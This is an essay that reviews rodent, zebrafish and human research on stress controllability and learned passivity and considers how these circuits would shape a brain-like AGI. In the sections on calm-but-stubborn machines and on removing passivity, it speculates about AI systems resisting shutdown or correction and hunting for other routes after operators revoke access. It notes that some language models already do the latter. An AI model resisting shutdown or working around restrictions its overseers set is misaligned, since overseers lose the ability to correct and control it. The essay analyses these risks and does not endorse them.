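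Real control had less effect in people than the rat studies would suggest. It reduced helplessness but made no clear difference to anxiety or depressed mood. It reduced general negative feelings only in women, which is roughly the opposite of the sex difference in rats, and that result depended on how the researchers treated outliers.

Meier and colleagues also tried to create the feeling of control by persuasion. Before the uncontrollable shocks, they told half of the 80 participants that a questionnaire put them in the top 10% for coping skills, and asked them to describe three difficult situations they had handled well. This had no effect on any outcome. It didn't even raise people's confidence that they could cope, so we can't tell from the study whether greater confidence would have helped.

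In *Sense of control buffers against stress*, Fielder, Shi and colleagues (2026) raised participants' sense of control. About two-thirds of the 295 adults in their experiment played an easy version of a game in which they stopped a spinning wheel at the right place, and the rest watched relaxing videos. Everyone then faced either a mild reading task or the prospect of a stressful social test. Self-reported stress rose by 12.8 points in the game group and 20.6 points in the video group. It also fell further in the game group once people learned that the test would not take place.

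The comparison is weaker than the rat design because nobody played the game without control. The players were also winning, and doing something active, and either of those might have helped. Fielder and colleagues found in both this experiment and a separate one with 473 adults that people who felt less in control of the game felt more stressed, even after allowing for how often they won and how hard they found it. But that is a correlation within the game, and it doesn't identify what carried over to the later stressor. It is also unclear whether this is immunization in the rats' sense. The game helped about equally whether people played to win money or to avoid losing it, whereas rats needed an unpleasant event for the protection to form. (Everyone had been through a mild stressor before the game, which might have been enough.)

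Brain scans add another reason not to assume that the human circuit is the same as the rat circuit. In *Controllability over stressor decreases responses in key threat-related brain areas*, people who could end a shock and a loud noise had a weaker response in the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis than their yoked partners. In rats, the difference appears only further along the circuit, in the raphe.

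### Winning and trying harder

So far the intact circuit looks like a source of calm. It also makes rats harder to push around.

The loop that detects control overlaps with circuitry that animals use in contests for rank. Baratta's group tested the connection by putting three or four rats in a cage with a cold floor and one warm spot, big enough for one rat. In *Prior experience with behavioral control over stress facilitates social dominance* (Coleman, Costanza-Chavez and colleagues), male rats that had had control over shock a week earlier held the warm spot for longer and pushed back more often. Yoked rats, which had received the same shocks without control, spent about as long there as rats that had had no shock, so the advantage comes from having had control and not only from avoiding the harm done by shock. Silencing the prelimbic cortex during the controllable shocks removed the advantage.

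This seems to reflect greater effort rather than aggression. Baratta and colleagues think prelimbic activity makes an animal start and sustain more effort. The thesis by Costanza-Chavez supports them, because control over shock also made rats work harder at tasks with no rival, such as pushing a bottle through a tube. There was a hint of this in the 1967 dogs too. During inescapable shock, dogs that had earlier had control pressed the useless panels more than dogs that had had no earlier shocks.

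Costanza-Chavez found that stable dominance protects rats against inescapable shock, much as control does, though it leaves their hormonal response unchanged. If control helps an animal win and winning protects it from stress, the two could reinforce each other over time, but the experiments tested each step separately.

### Control and the price of thinking

Effort can also be mental. An agent with limited computing power has to decide how long to think before acting. *Controllability and Resource-Rational Planning* (Lieder, Goodman and Huys, 2013) shows why that decision should depend on how much control the agent believes it has. The agent in the paper's model has to choose actions that affect what happens next while dividing its limited computation among those choices.

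For example, an agent might have two options, one worth 10 points more than the other. It picks the better one half the time without thinking and 90% of the time with thinking. If its choice always takes effect, thinking gains it an average of 0.4 × 10 = 4 points. If its choice takes effect only a fifth of the time, and chance decides the rest, thinking gains it an average of just 0.8 points. If thinking uses up 1 point, it is worthwhile only in the first case.

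In this model, the more control an agent believes it has, the more mental effort is worthwhile. Like depressed patients, an agent that believes it has no control is less likely to repeat a choice that was rewarded or to avoid one that led to a loss. This is a theoretical result about what an efficient agent should do, so it applies to machines more directly than the rat findings do. But it concerns the agent's estimate of its control, and a machine could estimate that accurately without a stress circuit.

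If the detector did feed a machine's planner, an accurate detector would let the machine stop thinking hard about things it can't change. A detector that overestimated control because of past success would keep the machine looking for options after it should have stopped.

### Calm or stubborn

Suppose an AGI with the whole circuit intact has spent its training learning to avoid penalties. If the rat results carry over, this long history of controlling unpleasant events would leave it thoroughly immunized. An AGI that had never encountered anything unpleasant might not be. How would the immunized AGI react when people interrupted its work, retrained it or switched it off?

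An immunized agent might stay calm when it is corrected. To the agent, correction might be an unpleasant event that it can't stop, like the shocks in the plastic tube. Immunized rats get through those shocks without the usual fear, and their protection carries over from shock to social defeat, so the agent's might carry over from training penalties to shutdown. If some resistance to oversight comes from distress, as when a frightened dog bites the vet, an immunized agent would resist less.

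The comparison to a frightened dog is the weak point. In the rat circuit, the stress response makes animals less aggressive and less likely to flee. Suppressing it makes a rat less afraid but also readier to act, and this research doesn't show that such a rat is easier to handle. An immunized agent might still be distressed, since having control doesn't weaken a rat's hormonal stress response. An agent could also resist shutdown calmly, because it can't finish its task once it is off.

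The opposite prediction is that a history of success would make the agent push harder, including against its overseers. The warm spot, the bottle and the dogs that kept pressing support this prediction. The dogs' extra pressing was harmless because their panels did nothing. But a capable agent that kept trying, and that thought planning was worth the effort, might find something that worked.

This prediction also has problems. In the warm spot test, rats compete with their cage-mates for the same thing, which isn't much like the relationship between a machine and the people responsible for it. Control made the rats put in more effort, but the effect of that effort depends on the goal behind it. An agent that wanted to be correctable might put the extra effort into helping its overseers. If accepting correction was the action that reliably ended penalties in training, the agent would also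 have learned to exercise control by cooperating. No one knows whether that would carry over to a shutdown it had strong reasons to avoid.

The two predictions are compatible, because the same treatment made rats both less fearful and more persistent. Persistence is the better supported prediction about behaviour because experimenters measured it directly, while the idea that calm rats would cooperate more is an extra assumption. An AGI with the circuit intact could therefore be both calm and stubborn. That might make it very useful on hard problems, but its overseers couldn't take its calmness as a sign that it had accepted their decision.

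## Removing the detector while the stress response remains

A designer who didn't want a calm but stubborn AGI might remove the control detector and leave the rest of the circuit alone. The AGI would still have a stress response that ends in passivity, but controlling the source of stress would no longer switch that response off. Experimenters have produced roughly this condition in male rats by interfering with their brains, and female rats seem to have it without any intervention, at least in the standard experiment.

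### Silencing the prefrontal cortex

*Medial prefrontal cortex determines how stressor controllability affects behavior and dorsal raphe nucleus* (Amat, Baratta and colleagues, 2005) reports the best-known experiment, which used muscimol to silence the medial prefrontal cortex of some rats before a session of tail shocks. Each of the usual three groups (control over the shocks, yoked and no shock) included both rats with a silenced prefrontal cortex and rats with a working one.

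The wheel task gets harder as the rat gets faster. Amat and colleagues described the laboratory's procedure in their 2006 paper. The rat gets 100 shocks about a minute apart, and at first a quarter turn of the wheel ends each one. After three fast escapes in a row the requirement increases, and it keeps rising, up to four full turns, as long as the rat stays fast. If the rat takes more than 30 seconds, the shock ends anyway and the requirement drops back to a quarter turn. The task requires sustained turning, so a rat can't do well at it by twitching. Baratta and colleagues report that the silenced rats performed normally and learned at the same rate as the others.

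But having control didn't protect them. Serotonin in their dorsal raphe nucleus rose as much as it did in rats without control. Later they froze more and did badly at escaping in a shuttle box, as rats without control also did. Silencing made no difference to the yoked rats or to the rats that weren't shocked, so the drug alone doesn't make a rat passive.

The details of the escape test matter for any comparison with a machine. In the laboratory's standard version, the rat can end the shock by crossing the box once in the first few trials, but must cross and come back in the next 25. Amat and colleagues note that the deficit appears in this second set. So a passive rat still moves and can manage a simple escape, but it does badly when escape takes two steps and the first brings no relief.

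Treating this as removal of the detector is a problem because the prelimbic cortex, part of the area Amat's group silenced, contains both cells that belong to the detection loop and the cells that quiet the raphe. Since both kinds were silenced at once, we can't tell which loss did the damage. In a machine, this would be like deleting the detector and cutting its output wire in the same edit.

### Blocking learning in the striatum

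A second experiment avoids much of this problem by interfering with a different part of the loop, the dorsomedial striatum. Learning there depends partly on NMDA receptors, which allow connections between neurons to change with experience. Kim (2014), in *The Posterior Dorsal Medial Striatum and the Effects of Controllability during Stress*, injected a drug that blocks these receptors into the region about five minutes before rats began a session of shocks they could end. Other rats got the same drug in the dorsolateral striatum, the habit region.

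Both groups learned to turn the wheel as well as untreated rats. In the dorsolateral group, serotonin in the raphe rose briefly and fell back, as it normally does in a rat with control, but in the dorsomedial group it stayed high. The two groups differed from about 40 minutes into the session until Kim stopped taking samples.

A day later, Kim put a juvenile rat into each adult's cage for three minutes and timed how long the adult spent investigating it. Rats usually investigate juveniles readily, and doing so less is a sign of anxiety. The dorsomedial group investigated as little as rats that had been given no control, while the dorsolateral group behaved normally. *Control over a stressor involves the posterior dorsal striatum* reports the same pattern for both serotonin and anxiety, but it came from the same laboratory in the same year, so it isn't an independent replication.

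The evidence on passivity is weaker. Kim also ran the shuttle box test a day after the shocks, but the results were erratic in every group. Kim suggests that sore paws or a different type of shuttle box may have been to blame. A delayed version gave clearer results. Kim gave rats the drug before controllable shocks, gave them inescapable shocks a week later, and tested their escape the next day. The dorsomedial group escaped more slowly than rats that went through the same sequence without the drug, but faster than rats with no earlier experience of control. Blocking the receptors therefore removed some of the protection against passivity and apparently all of the protection against social anxiety.

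This is the closest anyone has come to this design, because the drug didn't act on the prelimbic cells that quiet the raphe. Kim also suggests that the striatum may have its own route to the raphe through the habenula. If so, the drug might have damaged stress suppression as well as detection. However, *Activation of a Habenulo–Raphe Circuit* found that control doesn't reduce the habenula's input to the raphe, which counts against this possibility.

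### Female rats

In female rats, control fails to protect against the effects of stress even without a drug. *Behavioural and neural sequelae of stressor exposure are not modulated by controllability* (2018) tested females in the usual three conditions. They learned to turn the wheel, but control didn't reduce activation of the raphe or prevent the later fear, loss of interest in juvenile rats or poor escape. The prelimbic cells that project to the raphe were no more active with control than without it.

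However, when the researchers activated the prelimbic cortex with a drug, control did protect the females. So female rats have the stress response and a working pathway to suppress it, but without the drug, nothing in this task activates that pathway.

McNulty, Fallon and colleagues (2023), in *Elevated prefrontal dopamine interferes with the stress-buffering properties of behavioral control*, examined why control did not protect females. Shock raised dopamine in the prelimbic cortex of both sexes. In males with control the rise was brief, but in females it lasted through the whole session and beyond. Too much dopamine there can impair the prefrontal cortex and strengthen habits. When the team blocked one type of dopamine receptor in the prelimbic cortex of females before the session, the activity that accompanied wheel-turning shifted from the habit region of the striatum to the goal-directed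 region, and control became protective.

This experiment changed which system learned the escape, and the protection changed with it. That makes it more persuasive than the brain activity alone, or than *Functional networks activated by controllable and uncontrollable stress in male and female rats*, which compared activity across 28 brain regions. The regions' activity was most strongly linked in females without control and more weakly in males with control. That pattern fits the behaviour, but it could be a result of the difference in protection rather than its cause.

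Female rats may still be able to detect control. Baratta and colleagues point out that the wheel task may itself encourage habits, because extra effort doesn't reliably bring faster relief. Female rats working for sugar on a similarly loose schedule form habits sooner than males do. A task with a tighter link between effort and relief might engage the females' goal-directed system without any drug.

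| Rats that could end the shocks | Learned the wheel? | Serotonin in the raphe | Behaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Males, untreated | Yes | Brief rise | Normal |
| Males, prefrontal cortex silenced | Yes | Stayed high | Poor escape, more freezing |
| Males, dorsomedial receptors blocked | Yes | Stayed high | Less social contact; escape test inconclusive |
| Males, dorsolateral receptors blocked | Yes | Brief rise | Normal social contact |
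| Females, untreated | Yes | Stayed high | Poor escape, more fear, less social contact |

All five kinds of rat had control and used it, but three of them got none of the usual benefit the next day. An animal can therefore exercise control without its stress system responding to it, and watching the animal perform the task won't reveal this.

Evidence from female rats also suggests that a detector can fail without being damaged. Baratta and colleagues note that animals usually start a new task with the goal-directed system and shift to habit with practice. A brain-like AGI with an undamaged detector might also shift to habit in work it had practised heavily, and then get no relief from succeeding at it. This is speculative, since rats that have already learned they have control keep some protection.

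### Why the passivity wears off

The passivity of a rat without a working detector should fade within two or three days, as the receptors that inhibit the raphe's serotonin cells recover.

Researchers tested this brake by bathing slices of raphe in serotonin and recording how much the cells slowed. The brake was weak a day after inescapable shock but had returned to normal within a week. The number of receptors hadn't fallen, so they seem to have become less responsive, a change a cell can reverse fairly quickly.

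The same recordings link the brake to the detector. Controllable shock usually leaves the brake intact, but when the researchers silenced the prefrontal cortex during the session, controllable shock weakened the brake too.

The rat recovers if it has no more bad experiences while the brake is weak, but repeated bad experiences may start other changes. Giovanniello, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that chronic stress in male and female mice disrupts learning about actions and outcomes and encourages inflexible habits. This happens partly because stress weakens the activity that rewards normally trigger in a pathway from the amygdala to the dorsomedial striatum. That activity helps the mouse learn what its actions achieve.

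The dorsomedial striatum is part of the control detector, so the two effects may reinforce each other. Unrelieved stress could push an animal towards habit, and an animal acting from habit gets less relief from control. However, Giovanniello and colleagues studied chronic stress in general, not its effects in animals without the detector.

### People with frontal damage

It would be unethical to silence a person's prefrontal cortex and then give them shocks, but strokes and tumours sometimes damage the area. Tafet and Ortiz Alonso mention a proposal that the rat's prelimbic cortex corresponds to Brodmann area 32, a strip along the inner surface of the human frontal lobe. Damage around there can cause a marked loss of initiative. People with the milder form, abulia, may answer questions sensibly but start very little themselves. In the severe form, akinetic mutism, a person lies awake and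 can follow things with their eyes but hardly moves or speaks, although they aren't paralysed.

The neurologist Antonio Damasio described one such case in *Descartes' Error* (1994). After a stroke damaged the inner and upper parts of both frontal lobes, a woman became almost motionless and silent. When she recovered, she told him that her silence hadn't distressed her and that she'd had nothing to say.

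Damasio's patient is a poor match for a person whose control detector has stopped working. Rats with a silenced prefrontal cortex are frightened, and they are passive only after shock. She was not frightened, and people with damage like hers can lack initiative with no stressor at all. A stroke in this area can also destroy nearby regions that start movements, along with fibres connecting the frontal lobe to the striatum, and it may affect how much a person wants anything. The human cases show that general intelligence can survive without much initiative, at least in the milder form, but not what losing the detector alone would do.

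### What the machine would be like

A brain-like AGI with the stress response but no detector would probably look normal on its first short task. The rats whose detector was silenced learned to turn the wheel as quickly as usual, and the damage appeared only later, when they were tested in a different box.

It would have more trouble with long tasks. A simple invented model shows why. Let L be the machine's stress level at the end of a day and n the number of setbacks it had that day. Half of the previous day's stress carries over, and a control signal c, between 0 and 1, blocks a share of the new stress:

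L ← L/2 + n(1 − c)

Suppose the machine becomes passive when L reaches 15. With no detector, c is always 0. At five setbacks a day, L climbs towards 10, so it never reaches 15. At ten a day, L is 10 after the first day and 15 after the second, and the machine becomes passive. If a working detector registered that the machine's actions were making a difference and set c to 0.8, the same ten setbacks would add only 2 a day, and L would stay below 4.

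An AGI searching for a fault in a large program might try a hundred explanations before it found the right one. Most of those failures would be useful because each would rule something out, but the stress response would be the same as if the AGI had failed a hundred times on an impossible problem. The machine would tend to give up at the point in a project where that wasted the most work. By then it would probably also be worse at learning a new approach, like the rats that mastered the wheel and then did badly in the shuttle box. If it resembled the rats that had trouble with crossing twice, it might do worst on problems where the first few steps bring no visible improvement.

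A developer could easily miss this if every test is short and starts from a fresh copy of the machine, because stress never has time to build up. The machine could pass thousands of such tests and still fail in its second week of use. Someone might also mistake its passivity for obedience, but a passive machine doesn't necessarily resist oversight less.

Several parts of this prediction could be wrong. The rat evidence concerns electric shocks, and no experiment here shows that ordinary failures at work accumulate in the same way. A machine might also learn through its general intelligence that its efforts were paying off, although that knowledge wouldn't help unless it reached the stress response. L is also much simpler than the brain's stress response. Yamamoto, Hirakata and Toda (2026), in *Neural signaling mechanisms in depression*, describe distinct groups of cells in the raphe that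 affect mood, motivation and stress differently, so a faithful copy might not have a single stress level.

### Leaving out the shocks

One objection is that a machine has no tail to shock, and that the missing detector does no harm if nobody gives the machine anything similar that would trigger its stress response.

This would work for a machine that never had setbacks, but such a machine would have little to learn from, because a brain-like AGI learns partly from things going worse than it expected. Using only rewards wouldn't remove such events, since the absence of an expected reward is a disappointment. In 2007, Masayuki Matsumoto and Okihide Hikosaka found that cells in the lateral habenula of monkeys fire when an expected reward fails to arrive, and the habenula is one of the regions that excite the raphe. If a designer copied that connection, the machine's disappointments would activate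 its stress response.

The objection still has some merit, because missing out on an expected reward might never cause passivity, however often it happened. The rats received 80 to 100 painful shocks in a session, and being defeated by another rat, which also activates the raphe, isn't mild either. The rat experiments don't show whether repeated mild setbacks would have the same effect. If they wouldn't, a developer who kept the machine's setbacks mild could use this design with few drawbacks.

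The other option is to keep the setbacks and reduce the stress they cause. *Running Reduces Uncontrollable Stress-Evoked Serotonin and Potentiates Stress-Evoked Dopamine Concentrations* reports that weeks of running lower the amount of serotonin that inescapable stress releases in the dorsal striatum of rats. Earlier work by the same laboratory suggests that this release is necessary for the rats' later problems with escaping. The response can therefore be reduced without giving the animal any control over the shock. This should be easier in software, where the designer could multiply each setback's effect by a small number.

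In the invented model, halving the effect of each setback lets the machine cope with ten a day, but at twenty a day it becomes passive on the second day, as before. Turning the stress down raises the number of setbacks the machine can take equally for hard problems and hopeless ones. With a detector, the machine could get through twenty setbacks a day on a problem where it was making progress and still stop on one where it wasn't. If the designer turns the stress down so far that the machine never becomes passive, the response no longer does anything, and removing it would be simpler.

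A better fix might be to reset the stress level at the start of each task, so that stress from earlier tasks wouldn't impair the next one. A machine wouldn't have to wait for receptors to recover, as rats do, and the reset would take the developer almost no effort. It wouldn't help within a single long task unless the developer also reset the level partway through. Someone, or some program, would then have to decide when the machine's lack of success no longer counted as a reason to stop, which is much of what the detector was for.

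### If the machine could suffer

Nobody knows whether a brain-like AGI could suffer, but if it could, this would be a cruel way to build one. The machine would keep the source of its distress but lose something that relieves it, so it could succeed at its work and still get no relief. Keeping the detector wouldn't guarantee a comfortable machine, since control doesn't reduce a rat's hormonal stress response. But the rats whose detection failed were more fearful or anxious afterwards. A company might also run thousands of copies of this machine at once. The distress could be hard to notice, because a passive machine might not complain. Nobody could tell from its silence whether it was more like the frightened rats or like Damasio's patient, who wasn't distressed at all.

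## Removing the stress and passivity response itself

Without the stress and passivity response, the machine should never become passive, so the detector would have nothing to suppress. Removing only the detector has the opposite effect and leaves a machine that gives up too easily. In the invented model of daily setbacks, removing the response would keep L at zero even on the worst day. The designer could then delete the detector too, or keep it for its other uses. Keeping it might still make a difference, because control seems to make rats try harder as well as prevent passivity.

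### Rats without a working raphe

The animal closest to this design is a rat whose dorsal raphe nucleus doesn't work. In 1993, Steven Maier and colleagues studied rats with damage to the raphe and others with damage to the amygdala. A day after inescapable shock, they put the rats in a shuttle box and measured freezing and escape. The rats with raphe damage escaped normally, whereas silencing the prefrontal detector makes rats passive even after shocks they could control. The rats with raphe damage were still frightened when they arrived in the box, but new shocks there didn't produce the exaggerated fear that usually follows inescapable shock. The rats with amygdala damage showed little fear but still failed to escape.

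This counts against the idea that shocked rats fail to escape because they are too scared to move. It also means that deleting the passivity wouldn't by itself make a machine fearless.

Lesions are imprecise because they destroy the raphe's other neurons along with its serotonin cells. In 1995, Maier's group instead used a drug that temporarily quiets the serotonin cells by acting on the receptors that normally slow them. Injected near the raphe before inescapable shock, the drug prevented both the exaggerated fear and the poor escape. It also reversed both when given before the later test. So the rats could still learn to escape after the shock, and the raphe had to be active during the test for these effects to appear. If a machine worked the same way, its designer could restore normal behavior after uncontrollable stress by switching the response off.

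Blocking serotonin further along the pathway can be more selective. According to *Causal links between serotonin dynamics and cued fear learning*, a drug that blocks one type of serotonin receptor in the amygdala reduced anxiety only in previously stressed animals. This suggests that a designer could remove at least part of the response without much effect on calm behaviour.

Removing serotonin altogether gives less clear results. *Serotonin Deficiency Increases Context-Dependent Fear Learning Through Modulation of Hippocampal Activity* describes mice that lack brain serotonin for life. As expected, they make more escape-like movements when shocked, but they also learn fear faster than normal mice. Because a lifelong lack of serotonin can change how the brain develops, these mice may be a poor guide to the effects of switching the response off in an adult.

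In *Dorsal Raphe 5-HT Neurons Utilize, But Do Not Generate, Negative Aversive Prediction Errors*, Walker, Suthard and colleagues (2022) killed only the serotonin cells of the raphe in male and female rats. The rats then learned three cues, which were followed by a shock never, 37.5% of the time or always. They told the cues apart as well as other rats did, but when shocks stopped following the 37.5% cue, they were slower to stop fearing it. The raphe therefore not only makes an animal passive but also helps it learn that a danger has passed. A designer who deleted the whole module from a faithful copy might get a machine that kept trying but was slow to lose old fears.

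### Fish that keep swimming

In rats, passivity is a default that control switches off. Larval zebrafish instead have a system that adds up failures and then stops the fish.

Yu Mu and colleagues described this system in 2019 in *Glia Accumulate Evidence that Actions Are Futile and Suppress Unsuccessful Behavior*. They held zebrafish in place in a virtual-reality setup with moving stripes. Zebrafish try to keep their position in a current, so stripes that drift forward make them swim. Normally the stripes then move back, as they would if the fish had advanced. When Mu and colleagues withheld this feedback, swimming had no visible effect. After tens of seconds of this, the fish stopped swimming for about as long.

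Whole-brain recordings showed that when a swim failed, certain neurons that release norepinephrine fired and excited radial astroglia, a type of non-neuronal brain cell. Calcium built up in the astroglia as failures accumulated, and the astroglia then suppressed swimming. Destroying cells in this pathway made fish give up less, while activating the pathway artificially made them passive.

*Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling* (Chen, Duque and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tracked how vigorously the fish swam with their tails free. When swimming failed to produce feedback, the fish first tried harder, with stronger, struggle-like movements, and then went still for tens of seconds. The same norepinephrine neurons drive both phases, but through different receptors.

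The drug prazosin blocks the receptors through which norepinephrine excites the glia. It did not affect the burst of effort but suppressed the stopping, so the fish swam vigorously for longer. Since a drug in the water can act on many kinds of cell, Chen and colleagues also bred fish whose glia carried an extra pump for removing calcium. These fish had shorter passive spells but otherwise behaved like their siblings. The glia act by releasing ATP. Enzymes outside the cells convert it into adenosine, which excites neurons that halt swimming. Caffeine, which blocks adenosine receptors, also made the fish less passive without changing how often they struggled.

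If a designer copied both phases of the response, a burst of effort followed by stopping, and then removed only the stopping, the machine wouldn't go back to ordinary effort when something failed. It might continue the burst.

The fish and rat results differ in both mechanism and timing. The fish respond to the absence of control within seconds, whereas in the revised rat theory the brain detects the presence of control, and the rats' passivity lasts for days. Zebrafish also seem to have something closer to the rat's response. *Larval Zebrafish as a Model for Mechanistic Discovery in Mental Health* (Tan, Ang and Wee, 2022) reviews a separate test in which inescapable shock makes the larvae passive and their habenula overactive. Animals may have several ways of giving up, and removing one could leave the others.

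### What stopping saves

A fish that stops swimming against a current drifts backwards, so stopping must have some benefit that makes up for this. One possible benefit is saving oxygen. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *A neuron-glia circuit anticipates hypoxia to regulate organismal oxygen use* that the norepinephrine neurons and glia that respond to futile swimming also help fish avoid running short of oxygen.

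When Zhang and colleagues halved the oxygen in the water, oxygen in the fish's brains fell by about 80% within five minutes. Swimming lowered it by about another 2% every ten seconds, and it kept falling for several seconds after the fish stopped. A fish that waited for its oxygen to drop would therefore stop too late. The circuit avoids this by combining the current oxygen level with a record of recent swimming. Calcium in the glia rises about eight seconds before oxygen falls, and the fish pauses and breathes faster. A model that included recent swimming explained four times as much of the variation in the fish's behaviour as one based on current oxygen alone.

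With the glia disabled, fish in low-oxygen water swam much as they did in normal water. Zhang and colleagues don't report whether those fish were more likely to die, so the survival benefit is plausible but unmeasured. Still, that benefit would give passivity a clear purpose, which is to stop an animal from using up what it can't quickly replace. An AGI doesn't need oxygen, but it uses computing time and money, and it can exhaust the patience of the people it works for.

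### When the simpler guess is better

There is also a statistical argument for falling back on built-in behaviour when actions don't matter, which Hayley Dorfman and Samuel Gershman set out in *Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection*. They suppose that the brain runs two predictors of reward, a Pavlovian one that uses only the cue and an instrumental one that uses the cue and the action. These resemble the spectator and actor models, but they predict rewards instead of the next state.

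The instrumental predictor can represent everything the Pavlovian one can and more. However, it has to divide its experience among the possible actions, so each estimate is based on fewer cases. Early on, this makes it more likely to overfit, meaning to fit patterns to chance results. That risk is worth taking if actions affect outcomes, but otherwise the extra flexibility only adds errors.

Let θ(s) be the estimated chance of reward after cue s, and θ(s, a) the estimate after cue s and action a. The instrumental system values each action at θ(s, a). The Pavlovian system can't compare actions, so it follows a fixed rule of approaching whatever promises reward. It values acting at θ(s) and not acting at zero. The brain then averages the two:

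V(s, a) = w · V_Pavlovian(s, a) + (1 − w) · V_instrumental(s, a)

The weight w is the probability, given everything so far, that actions make no difference. It depends on a running total of evidence, E:

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−E))

E changes by log[θ(s) / θ(s, a)] after a reward and by log[(1 − θ(s)) / (1 − θ(s, a))] after no reward. The predictor that assigned the higher probability to the actual result gains weight.

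Suppose a reward arrives half the time whatever the agent does, and the Pavlovian estimate is correctly 0.5. Acting has gone well so far by chance, so the instrumental estimate for acting is 0.7. Each time the agent acts, E falls by 0.34 if a reward follows and rises by 0.51 if not. The two outcomes are equally common, so E rises by about 0.09 a trial on average. If acting really were rewarded 70% of the time, E would instead fall by about 0.08 a trial on average. Twenty trials at these rates would raise w from 0.5 to 0.85 in the first case and lower it to 0.16 in the second.

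Dorfman and Gershman tested the theory in two online experiments. They excluded almost a third of recruits because of inaccuracy, leaving 185 and 129 people. On each trial, people saw a coloured shape and had two seconds to press the space bar or not. Pressing earned a reward 75% of the time for one shape, and not pressing did so 75% of the time for another. The level of control was set through a third shape, for which pressing earned a reward half the time in the low-control version and 80% of the time in the high-control version.

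Someone with no Pavlovian pull towards acting should do equally well on the first two shapes. People did better on the shape that called for pressing, and this gap was larger in the low-control version, as the theory predicts. But the difference between versions was small (0.31 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.18 in the other) and only just significant in both. A model in which w changed with experience fitted people's choices much better than one in which w stayed fixed, which is stronger evidence. The pull also faded with practice.

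The first two shapes were rewarded at the same rates in both versions. So lacking control over the third shape seems to have changed how people responded to the shapes they *could* control, much as the rats' passivity carries over from one box to another.

These experiments offered only rewards, but default passivity is a response to threats, where the built-in reaction is usually to hold back. *Neural signatures of arbitration between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection* (Gershman, Guitart-Masip and Cavanagh, 2021) reanalysed two earlier studies that included punishments. The model with a changing w again did best, and the pull towards acting for rewards was stronger when the model's estimate of control was lower. For punishments, the built-in pull barely changed with estimated control. In one of the studies, people at first pressed too readily even to avoid a loss, and held back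 too much only towards the end. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex was also higher when estimated control was low, which Gershman and colleagues hadn't expected. There is decent evidence that people fall back on built-in responses when they lack control, but much less evidence that this makes them passive under threat.

If the theory is right, a machine that always trusted its instrumental predictor would be prone to superstition, repeating routines that had once preceded success without causing it. More data corrects this, and a machine can often collect data faster than a rat can. A designer could also keep the Pavlovian system and delete only the response that runs through the raphe, since the formula for w does not involve stress.

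### When built-in caution helps and when it hurts

Two sets of simulations show what an agent gains and loses from a built-in response to danger. *Prospective and Pavlovian mechanisms in aversive behaviour* (Rigoli, Pezzulo and Dolan, 2016) simulated a rat that could press a lever, pull a chain or do nothing. After a black cue, pulling the chain avoided a shock 20% of the time, and the other two options never did. A rat controlled only by a goal-directed system learned to pull the chain.

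Rigoli and colleagues then added a Pavlovian system that made the rat freeze when it expected punishment. Most pulls still ended in shock, so the rat expected more punishment and froze more. Freezing guaranteed a shock, which made its expectations even worse. After a red cue, when pressing the lever always worked, the same rat learned without trouble. The built-in passivity was harmful on the problem that was hard but not hopeless, and many problems people would want an AGI to solve are like that.

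The case for keeping some fear comes from *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* (Mahajan, Tong and colleagues, 2025). Simulated agents had to cross a grid to a goal worth 1 point, and they lost 0.1 points for each painful square they entered on the way. A separate fear system learned which squares were painful and pushed the agent away from them. The fear system's influence, ω, ranged from 0 to 1.

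Over 1,000 attempts, moderate fear (ω = 0.5) reduced the agent's total pain but made it slower to reach the goal. At ω = 0.9, the agent did badly on both measures because it avoided pain so strongly that it had trouble finding the goal. Letting ω start high and fall as the agent's predictions improved worked best. This was nearly as safe as a fixed ω of 0.5 and much more efficient.

Another maze shows why a separate fear system might be useful. One side had a reward of 0.1, and the other had a reward of 1 beyond painful squares that subtracted at least 0.5 in total. An agent without the fear system went to each side about equally often, while agents with more fear chose the small, painless reward. An ordinary learner adds rewards and punishments together, so a large enough reward cancels any amount of pain. The fear system keeps a separate record of pain that rewards can't erase. Avoiding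 the larger reward looks foolish in this maze, but it would be sensible if the damage were permanent.

Mahajan and colleagues also had 28 people in virtual reality try to avoid electric shocks by reaching towards jellyfish or pulling back from them. A model in which fear varied fitted their choices and reaction times better than one with fixed fear, but simple measures of their behaviour showed no significant effect. The fear in this research makes an agent withdraw early in learning, whereas default passivity sets in after a long run of bad events. A designer could therefore remove the passivity and keep the caution, but would lose both by removing everything to do with threat.

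### What this machine would be like

A brain-like AGI without default passivity would probably be much better at long projects than one that had the response but no detector. After a hundred wrong explanations for a software fault, it would be as ready to try the next one as it was at the start. It wouldn't need to rest between tasks or have its stress level reset. If it could suffer, it might also have a better life, although the rats with raphe damage were still afraid.

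The drawback is that the machine could waste effort on problems it can't solve. If the fault were in the hardware, for example, it might keep rewriting the software until its budget ran out. This could also leave it less time for problems it can solve. A developer would at least see this happening, because a machine that won't stop trying is easier to notice than one that has slowed down.

A more serious worry is that it would push against obstacles, including ones people set up on purpose. Baratta and colleagues list reduced aggression among the typical effects of uncontrollable stress, so an animal without the response would stay readier to fight or flee. The zebrafish kept struggling when the stopping mechanism was blocked. If an operator revokes a machine's access to a server mid-task, and the machine treats each refused login as one more failed attempt, it will look for another way in,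 as some language models already do when they meet a restriction. A machine with default passivity might eventually stop trying.

This inference rests on indirect animal evidence. The rats were escaping shocks and the fish were swimming after stripes, and nobody had given them an instruction they could disobey. What a persistent machine does when it is denied access also depends on its goals. One that cared about staying within its permissions would keep looking for a permitted route.

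Removing default passivity takes away a restraint on the machine, but that restraint was never designed as a safeguard and would be a poor one. Passivity sets in only after prolonged failure, so it does nothing about a machine that gets past a restriction on the third try. It would also stop the machine's legitimate work as readily as its attempts to get past restrictions.

### Whether planning could do the stopping

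One could reply that a sensible agent doesn't need stress to make it quit, because it can weigh the downsides of another attempt against the likely gain.

A machine could give up at a sensible point without any stress. Suppose it assigns a 50% chance to a task being possible and, if it is, a 10% chance of success to each attempt. An attempt uses 1 unit and success brings in 40. Each failure lowers the chance that the task is possible, which falls to about 24% after 11 failures. Another attempt would then bring in less than 1 unit on average, so the machine stops.

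Some research on fear supports this reply. Mahajan and colleagues accept that an ordinary learning system might behave similarly if it gave more weight to punishments, and they don't claim that a separate fear system is necessary.

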